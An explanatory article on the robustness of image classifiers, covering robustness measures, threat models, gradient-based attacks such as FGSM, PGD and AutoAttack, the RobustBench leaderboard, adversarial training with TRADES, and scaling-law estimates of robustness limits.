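# Robustness of machine-learning models: attacks, certificates, corruption and distribution shift

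## What does it mean for a model to be robust?

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change. Inputs may change because someone alters them on purpose, because fog obscures a camera's view, or because a hospital uses a model trained on data from another hospital's patients. A model can handle one of these changes well and fail completely on another, so a claim of robustness means little unless its author specifies the kind and amount of change.

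Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a score for each label, converting the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returning the most probable label. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 when it gives 1%.

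Developers then count how often the model is right on a test set, a collection of examples that played no part in training. If D stands for the distribution from which training and test examples both come, and "~" for "drawn from", the count estimates

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ], for (x, y) ~ D

The formula carries an assumption that is easy to overlook, namely that future inputs will also come from D and arrive unaltered.

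### Four measures

Suppose an attacker may add a perturbation δ to each input, up to a budget ε. The natural measure is then

robust accuracy = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ], for (x, y) ~ D

An input counts as a failure if even one δ within the budget is harmful. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same idea in terms of loss, taking the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on each test input and averaging these over the inputs.

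Fog and blur have no interest in defeating the model, so an average suits them better than a minimum. With K fixed corruptions c₁ to c_K, each a degradation of stated kind and severity,

accuracy under corruption = (1/K) Σₖ Pr[ f(cₖ(x)) = y ], for (x, y) ~ D

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as the expected probability of correct classification over corruptions, with each corruption weighted by its approximate real-world frequency. A plain average treats snow and JPEG compression as equally common. Their formula for adversarial robustness puts the minimum over the perturbation δ outside the probability. Read literally, this requires the attacker to use the same perturbation on every image. An attacker has no reason to accept that restriction, and the resulting robustness figure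 can only be the same or higher than it would be without it.

A third measure concerns random perturbations around a single input:

probabilistic robustness at x = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y ], for δ ~ μ

Here μ is a stated distribution over perturbations, such as uniform noise on every pixel, and the simplest estimate is the fraction of many random draws that the model withstands. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes the quantity as the proportion of perturbed inputs that are not adversarial examples. He compares the model's answer with its own answer on the unperturbed input, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for this measure, compare with the true label instead. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the appeal of this measure is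 that it falls between average-case and worst-case performance, requiring the model to withstand most perturbations rather than all.

Finally, the model may meet data from a different distribution Q:

accuracy on a new distribution = Pr[ f(x) = y ], for (x, y) ~ Q

Under distribution shift, the test inputs need not be perturbed copies of the training inputs. For example, a model may be trained on data from one hospital's patients and tested on data from different patients at another hospital.

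Of these measures, only robust accuracy includes a worst case; the others are averages. A few hundred or a few thousand samples from the right distribution are enough to estimate an average, but random trials are a poor way to find a worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

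One inequality does connect the measures. An input that survives every perturbation within the budget also survives random ones from within it, so over the same inputs robust accuracy cannot exceed average probabilistic robustness. The reverse fails badly. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 94.85%. Under uniform noise of radius 0.03 its correct answers stayed correct with an average probability of 97.64%. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, its accuracy was 0%. (The noise figure covers only images that the network classified correctly to begin with; as a share of all test images it would be nearer 93%.)

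### Norms and budgets

Whether ‖δ‖ ≤ ε holds depends on how the size of δ is measured. If the pixels of a four-pixel grey image change in brightness by 3, 0, −4 and 0 levels, the four norms in common use give four different sizes for that change.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (3, 0, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
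| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 |

ℓ0 is commonly called a norm, although strictly it isn't one, since doubling a perturbation leaves its ℓ0 value unchanged. An ℓ0 budget lets an attacker change only a few values, but by any amount, while an ℓ∞ budget lets him change every value slightly.

A common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Computers usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The budget therefore lets every red, green and blue value move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Budgets in different norms do not convert directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation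 with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

### Threat models

A budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The attacker may want any error at all or one particular error. A malware writer, for example, wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake. What the attacker may change also depends on the task. A malicious program does not have to look like its original, but it must still work. An ℓp budget (the general name for limits in the norms above) is therefore a narrow model of real attackers. Carlini and colleagues still defend its use because it is precise and because a model that fails against these limited attacks will almost certainly fail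 against more realistic ones.

A white-box attacker knows the complete model, including its weights. Black-box attackers don't, but some can send the model unlimited queries and see its output probabilities, while others see only the final label or can send only a few queries. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, add a grey-box attacker, who typically knows which features the model uses and what kind of algorithm produced it, but not its weights or training data. They also doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the model, since anyone attacking an animal classifier knows it was trained on pictures of animals.

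Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. A model that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker with the same goals and budget, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

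### The first reports

Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Spammers were already doing much the same by hand, misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones. Many papers instead date the discovery of adversarial examples to 2014 and to deep networks, which Biggio and Roli call the primary misconception about the field.

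These early methods worked only on linear classifiers and a limited family of others. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, extended the idea to any classifier whose score has a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input move the score fastest. The main test was against a detector that counted keywords to identify malicious PDF files. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, and the ℓ1 norm limited how many. An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always got past a linear detector with 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who had to train a substitute detector on just 100 samples did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first looked much more robust because the search stalled where the score was nearly flat. The attack succeeded far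 more often once the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network return a chosen label, and found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried. In one experiment, a small network had a test error of 2% on handwritten digits. Perturbations with a typical size of 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 100%, while random noise of size 0.06 raised it to 2.2%.

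The perturbations also partly transferred to other networks. The same altered digits caused an error rate of 26.2% in a network of a different shape trained on the same data, and 5.9% in one trained on entirely separate data. Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that almost every image has one nearby.

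### A linear example

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation that does not rely on pockets. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total score. Suppose the classifier has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, every weight has magnitude m (some positive, some negative), and the budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

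An attacker who wants to raise the score adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each change then contributes +εm, and all the contributions add up:

worst-case change = ε × m × 3,072 ≈ 96m

Now choose each sign by the toss of a coin. Every value moves exactly as far as before, but about half the contributions cancel the other half. The average change is zero, and the standard deviation of a sum of independent terms grows only with the square root of their number:

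typical random change = ε × m × √3,072 ≈ 1.7m

The ratio is √3,072, or about 55. Suppose an image has a score of 10m, so the classifier gets it wrong if the score drops by more than 10m. Random signs at the full budget would cause an error only if they lowered the score by nearly six standard deviations, which happens roughly once in 200 million draws. An attacker needs only to shift about 2,550 of the 3,072 values by one brightness level each, an eighth of what the budget allows. A tester who tried a million random perturbations would very probably find no errors and might well call the model robust.

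With an ℓ∞ budget, the ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. If the classifier relied on only 100 of its inputs, the ratio could not exceed √100 = 10. With an ℓ2 budget, the ratio grows as the square root of the dimension whatever the weights are. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves this and also covers cases between random and adversarial noise. For example, an attacker confined to a random 1% of the available directions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an earlier example, in which a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerates at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise.

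Deep networks are not linear, so the arithmetic does not apply to them exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these networks are close enough to linear for the same mechanism to work, and their evidence is that perturbations computed from a linear approximation fool them. The same researchers found that training with random noise gave little protection, so robustness to noise does not imply robustness to an attacker. A network trained on digits with random noise of size ε still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

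### When the data themselves change

The distribution can shift from D to Q in several ways. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the standard classification sorts shifts by which part of that distribution stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the usual definitions.

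- **Covariate shift**, a shift in inputs: P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. A new hospital sees older patients, but a given scan means what it always meant.
- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. A disease becomes more common and looks the same in those who have it.
- **Concept shift**: the relation between x and y changes. Doctors adopt a new definition of the disease, and some scans that used to count as healthy no longer do.

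For label shift, Bayes' theorem gives an exact correction if the new frequencies are known and the model's probabilities were right under the old ones. If a disease goes from 1% of patients to 10%, a scan that indicated a 50% probability of disease under the old frequencies now indicates about 92%. No such formula is available after concept shift, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way that can only be learned from new labelled data.

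A real change can involve both covariate shift and concept shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift and a sudden change in loan policy as an example of concept shift. But if prices rise along with wages, the same income no longer indicates the same ability to repay, so the relation between income and repayment has changed too.

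The definitions can overlap, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes. When each input fully determines its label, a change in label frequencies alone meets the conditions for both label shift and covariate shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, nobody can tell the two apart from the data alone. A developer who wants to correct for a shift therefore needs some knowledge of what caused it.

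### Which measure for which problem

Someone defending a model against an attacker needs to know its robust accuracy under a threat model that resembles that attacker. Someone using a model in bad weather needs to know its accuracy under corruption, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs in use (engineers call these frequencies the operational profile). Someone moving a model to a new site needs to know its accuracy on the new distribution, and the direct way to measure this is to label a sample of that site's data. Probabilistic robustness suits small random disturbances such as sensor noise.

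Zhao similarly ties worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to safety and reliability, where it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold. Carlini and colleagues also see a use for worst-case measures outside security, because if a determined adversary cannot make a system fail, it is unlikely to fail by chance. That inference requires high robust accuracy and holds only for changes within the perturbation budget. Fog changes most pixels by far more than 8 levels, so robust accuracy at 8/255, whether high or zero, is very little guide to how a model will perform in fog.

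## How is robustness to attack measured?

Nobody can measure robust accuracy by trying every perturbation within the budget. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can usually take 17 levels, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly under an ℓp budget is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so the running time of any known exact method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network.

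Testers look for counterexamples using an attack, a program that searches the allowed perturbations for one that makes the model wrong. If the search succeeds, anyone can run the model on the altered input and confirm that the prediction is not robust. If it fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed one.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 40 of those 90. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%. Any figure measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the images tested, because a better attack might fool the model on more of them. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain that proofs give a lower bound but are much harder to obtain, and warn that an upper bound from a weak attack may be useless.

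### Following the gradient

Since random search rarely finds adversarial examples, most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced alongside their linear explanation, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL(x, y) is a list of slopes, one for each input value, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Every value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, as in the earlier linear example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the slopes may change a short distance from x, so one large step can miss a perturbation that causes an error. Carlini and Wagner note that Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to be fast, not to find the best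 perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh before each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping every value to within ε of its original and to the valid pixel range. The attack increases the loss, and is called "descent" because this is the same as decreasing the negative of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search at a random point within the budget. They can then repeat it from other starting points, and the attack succeeds if any run does.

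A linear model with two inputs shows the steps. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, and it predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The input (0.60, 0.40) is a true positive with a score of 0.30. The budget is ε = 0.12 in the ℓ∞ norm, and the step size is α = 0.08. The cross-entropy loss for this input is ln(1 + e^(−score)). Lowering the score raises the loss, so each step subtracts 0.08 from x₁ and adds 0.08 to x₂.

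| Stage | Input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Random start | (0.63, 0.35) | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| After step 1 | (0.55, 0.43) | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| After step 2, before projection | (0.47, 0.51) | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| After step 2, projected | (0.48, 0.51) | −0.05 | 0.72 |

The second step pushes x₁ to 0.47, below its limit of 0.48, so the projection moves it back to 0.48. The score is still negative after the projection, so the attack has succeeded. An attacker who stopped after one step would have found no adversarial example. FGSM would have reached the worst allowed point, (0.48, 0.52), where the score is −0.06, in a single step, because the slopes of a linear model are the same everywhere.

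The number of steps and their size have to suit the budget. Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8 brightness levels, using steps of 2 levels. Seven such steps can move a value by at most 14 levels, which is not enough to cross the full 16-level range that the budget allows. Their network, which was trained on PGD examples to make it more robust, had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On handwritten digits, increasing the attack from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and twenty starts lowered another network's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

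Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out a rare point with a much higher loss. It also covered only a few networks.

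### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD try to find a perturbation within a fixed budget that causes a misclassification. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that does so. This takes a search for a deep network, but the minimum can be calculated directly for the two-input model. A change to that model's input can suffice if it exceeds 0.30 / (2 + 1) = 0.10 in the ℓ∞ norm, or 0.30 / √5 ≈ 0.134 in the ℓ2 norm.

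Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack minimises a sum of two terms, in the form that *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives:

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( highest other score − score of target label, −κ )

Researchers also call these scores logits. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive while any other label scores higher than the target, the wrong label that the attacker wants. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once the target ties for the highest score. A larger κ leads to a more confident error because the term keeps falling after the target takes the lead. The attack keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 by writing the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays in that range for any w, and searching over w.

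The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing an error relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too low, the attack returns a tiny perturbation that doesn't fool the model, and if it is too high, the perturbation is larger than necessary. Attackers find a good value by binary search, which requires rerunning the attack for each value tried, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) notes. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can repeat the search for each one and keep the smallest successful perturbation.

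The extra work produces a distance for every image, from which a tester can estimate robust accuracy at any budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents its results as curves of robust accuracy against budget. These estimates are also upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, since a closer adversarial example may exist. For a comparison at one agreed budget, a fixed-budget attack usually takes less computation because it doesn't have to shrink a successful perturbation.

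### AutoAttack

PGD requires the tester to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss typically levels off after a few steps, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Their variant of PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

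Cross-entropy causes a different problem. Suppose a network gives three labels scores of 10, 8 and 5, the first label being correct. The probability of the correct label is about 88%, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiply all the scores by 100 and the network's answers stay the same, but that probability now differs from 1 by about e⁻²⁰⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the difference to zero, the gradient vanishes, and PGD stays where it is. This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

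DLR = −(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The DLR loss is −2/5 for scores of 10, 8 and 5, and multiplying the scores by 100 does not change it. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average measured robust accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, while replacing the most successful version of fixed-step PGD with APGD, which adapts its step size, lowered it by 1 or 2.

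AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** looks for any wrong label, in 100 steps.
- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. It can still make progress when cross-entropy has no usable gradient.
- **FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) is a minimum-norm attack, also run against nine targets. It succeeds if the smallest change it finds lies within the budget.
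- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries. It needs only the network's output scores, so it can work where gradients are useless.

Each attack misses different adversarial examples. The table shows the accuracy left on CIFAR-10 after Croce and Hein attacked networks by Atzmon and colleagues, Kim and Wang, and Xiao and colleagues, with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

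| | Atzmon | Kim and Wang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.30% | 91.51% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 79.67% | 56.64% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 41.16% | 35.93% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 40.73% | 35.41% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% | 61.30% | 20.44% |
| Worst result per image | 40.22% | 34.22% | 18.50% |

FAB was the strongest single attack on two of these networks but found no adversarial examples on the third. The bottom row counts an image as robust only if all four attacks failed on it. It is lower than any single result because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. Averaging the four results for Atzmon's network would give 52.4%, but this average isn't useful because a real attacker needs only one method to work.

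AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the network has classified correctly so far. The documentation for the RobustBench software, by Croce and colleagues, gives an example with 50 images and only the two APGD attacks. The network classified 46 of the images correctly. The first attack fooled it on 19 of them and the second on one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 of 50, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack had left 58%. On the same network, full AutoAttack leaves 59.53% on the CIFAR-10 test set, even though it is stronger than the two APGD attacks alone. The upper bound applies to the images tested, and with 50 images, chance alone can easily move the figure by 7 points.

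On many networks, a well-tuned PGD attack comes close to AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40 steps of PGD on a loss based on Carlini and Wagner's tends to give robust accuracy only about 1 point higher than AutoAttack does, with much less computation. AutoAttack is most valuable when a tester does not know whether PGD will come close to it on a particular network. It remains in common use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 images per model.

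AutoAttack adjusts its step sizes as the search progresses, but it does not adapt to the defence being tested. Researchers use the term "adaptive attack" only for attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes), they use budgets of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet's larger photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

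The rules exclude three kinds of defence: models whose gradients are generally zero, as happens when a model rounds its inputs coarsely; models that use randomness when classifying an image; and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input before classifying it. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, since it will omit any good defence of these kinds.

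AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that meet the rules. The leaderboard therefore has a second column for the best known estimate of robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation has produced. Another column flags potentially unreliable results. AutoAttack raises this warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have run, because an attacker who sees less of the model should not do better. Xiao's network triggered the warning, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut its robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

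Stronger attacks can also improve an evaluation that gave no warning of being weak. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) wrote a program that combines attacks by repeatedly adding the one that gains most for each extra step of computing. They tested the combinations on 45 leading RobustBench defences, without tuning them to any, and in 29 cases measured a lower robust accuracy than the best known estimate.

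In April 2026 the top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table for ℓ∞ attacks was a WideResNet-70-16 with a standard accuracy of 75.22%, measured on unaltered test images. Its robust accuracy was 42.67% under AutoAttack. Another attack, MALT, lowered this by one image in 10,000, to a best known robust accuracy of 42.66%. Attackers can therefore make the network fail on at least 57.34% of test images without changing any colour value by more than 8 levels. The row carries no reliability warning. It lists the network as using no extra data, although according to a note the developers trained it on 50 million additional synthetic images.

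The second row is for the same network with an added component called MeanSparse. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.78%, about 2 points higher than the original network's, but an adapted version of APGD, which substitutes an approximate gradient where the true one is unhelpful, lowered it to 42.25%. The leaderboard sorts by best known robust accuracy, so this network ranks below the original. Both networks' figures are upper bounds, so the order could still change.

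## How does adversarial training work, and what has it achieved?

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples. The developer attacks the network throughout its training and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014. Mądry and colleagues later stated the aim as a single objective:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], for (x, y) ~ D

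Here θ is the network's weights and E is the average over training examples. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The developer then looks for weights that minimize this loss on average, which is the outer minimum. With ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

Training on a fixed collection of adversarial examples isn't enough, because the attacker responds to the current weights. A network can learn to classify the whole collection correctly and still have other adversarial examples nearby. The developer therefore has to run the attack again at every training step, using the best perturbation that PGD finds as an approximation to the exact inner maximum.

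### One training step

The two-input model from the PGD example, with score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, is small enough to train by hand on the true positive (0.60, 0.40).

1. The attack finds the worst allowed point, (0.48, 0.52), where the score is −0.06 and the loss is 0.72.
2. The developer computes the slope of the loss at that point with respect to each of the model's three numbers. The slopes are −0.247 for the first weight, −0.268 for the second and −0.515 for the constant.
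3. Each number moves against its slope, here by a tenth of the slope's size. The new score is 2.025x₁ − 0.973x₂ − 0.449.

The score at (0.48, 0.52) is now +0.02. That is still the worst point within the budget, so the model classifies every allowed version of this input correctly. The same step may have made the model worse on other inputs, so training repeats the process many times over the whole training set.

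The steps are the same for an image network but take much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues process 1,024 or 2,048 images at a time and attack each with ten steps of PGD. They measure computation in forward passes, each of which computes the scores once. An ordinary training iteration counts as 3, because it needs one forward pass and a backward pass, which finds the slopes for the weights and takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

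Each PGD step needs gradients only for the pixels, so it takes about as much computation as 2 forward passes, and ten steps take 20. A version of the loss that also compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images adds 1 forward pass during the attack and the equivalent of 6 afterwards. The total is about 27, nine times the computation of ordinary training.

### TRADES

That version of the loss is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019):

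L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives for x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards answers that do not change under attack, whether or not they are correct, and β sets how much that counts.

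In a task with two labels, one network may be confident on a clean image but have an output that changes easily when the image is perturbed, while another may be less confident but have a more stable output.

| | Confident | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct label, clean | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probability of correct label, attacked | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| First term | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| KL divergence | 0.23 | 0 |
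| Loss with β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Loss with β = 5 | 1.24 | 0.36 |

Training favours the confident network when β = 1 and the steady one when β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use. A higher β therefore tends to raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the original TRADES network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network, with the same architecture, has 87.14% and 44.04%.

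The two terms correspond to the two ways an image can count against robust accuracy. Either the network misclassifies the original image, or it classifies the original correctly but an attack can change its answer. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench fails in the first way on 6.32% of test images and in the second way on 19.97%.

### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which a network's robust accuracy on test images falls while its robustness on the training images continues to improve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes the typical pattern with a ResNet-18. Developers usually reduce the size of the weight updates at set points in training, and robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction, then falls. In ordinary training, a network can often keep training long after it fits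 its training set without much harm to its test accuracy.

One remedy is to keep the weights from the peak. The developer should find the peak on separate validation images, because choosing it on the test set slightly inflates the reported result.

Another remedy is more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network that sees the same image hundreds of times can learn to resist attacks on that specific image. Developers now train a generative model on those images and use it to produce millions of new ones in the same style. A network that sees each image only once or twice has little opportunity to memorise it. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image.

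RobustBench lists several networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, whose developers used different amounts of synthetic data.

| Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

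The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But a hundredfold increase in images came with a gain of only 2 points, and switching to half as many images from a better generator came with a further gain of nearly 5.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of network size, amount of data and image quality separately. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. The seven settings had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, where 0 would be a perfect match.

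The researchers then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on test images, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. Lower-quality images raise E and reduce the part of the loss that more images can remove.

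Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is approximately a linear function of the loss: accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. The team's best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them unique, with an FID of 1.65. For this network, the three terms of the loss are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The researchers did not use this network to fit the formula, and its measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%.

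About four fifths of its predicted loss is the floor, the part that remains however many parameters and images are added. With unlimited parameters and data but the same image quality, the formula predicts a robust accuracy of about 84%. Also reducing the FID to 0 raises the prediction to about 90%, the formula's maximum.

People also scored close to 90% in a small test the team ran on images altered to fool this network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a network to that level would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. By their estimate, this would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 3,000 years, and is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best network.

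Such a long extrapolation deserves suspicion. The formula describes one family of networks on one small benchmark, and a more efficient training method could change its constants. The team also excluded small networks trained on large sets of good images from the fit, because they did worse than the formula predicts. The limit also depends on the choice of formula. A second one that the team fitted to the same kind of data has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same conversion turns into a limit of about 87%. The finding that scaling alone gives slow returns is more reliable than either limit, because it is based on sizes that the team actually trained.

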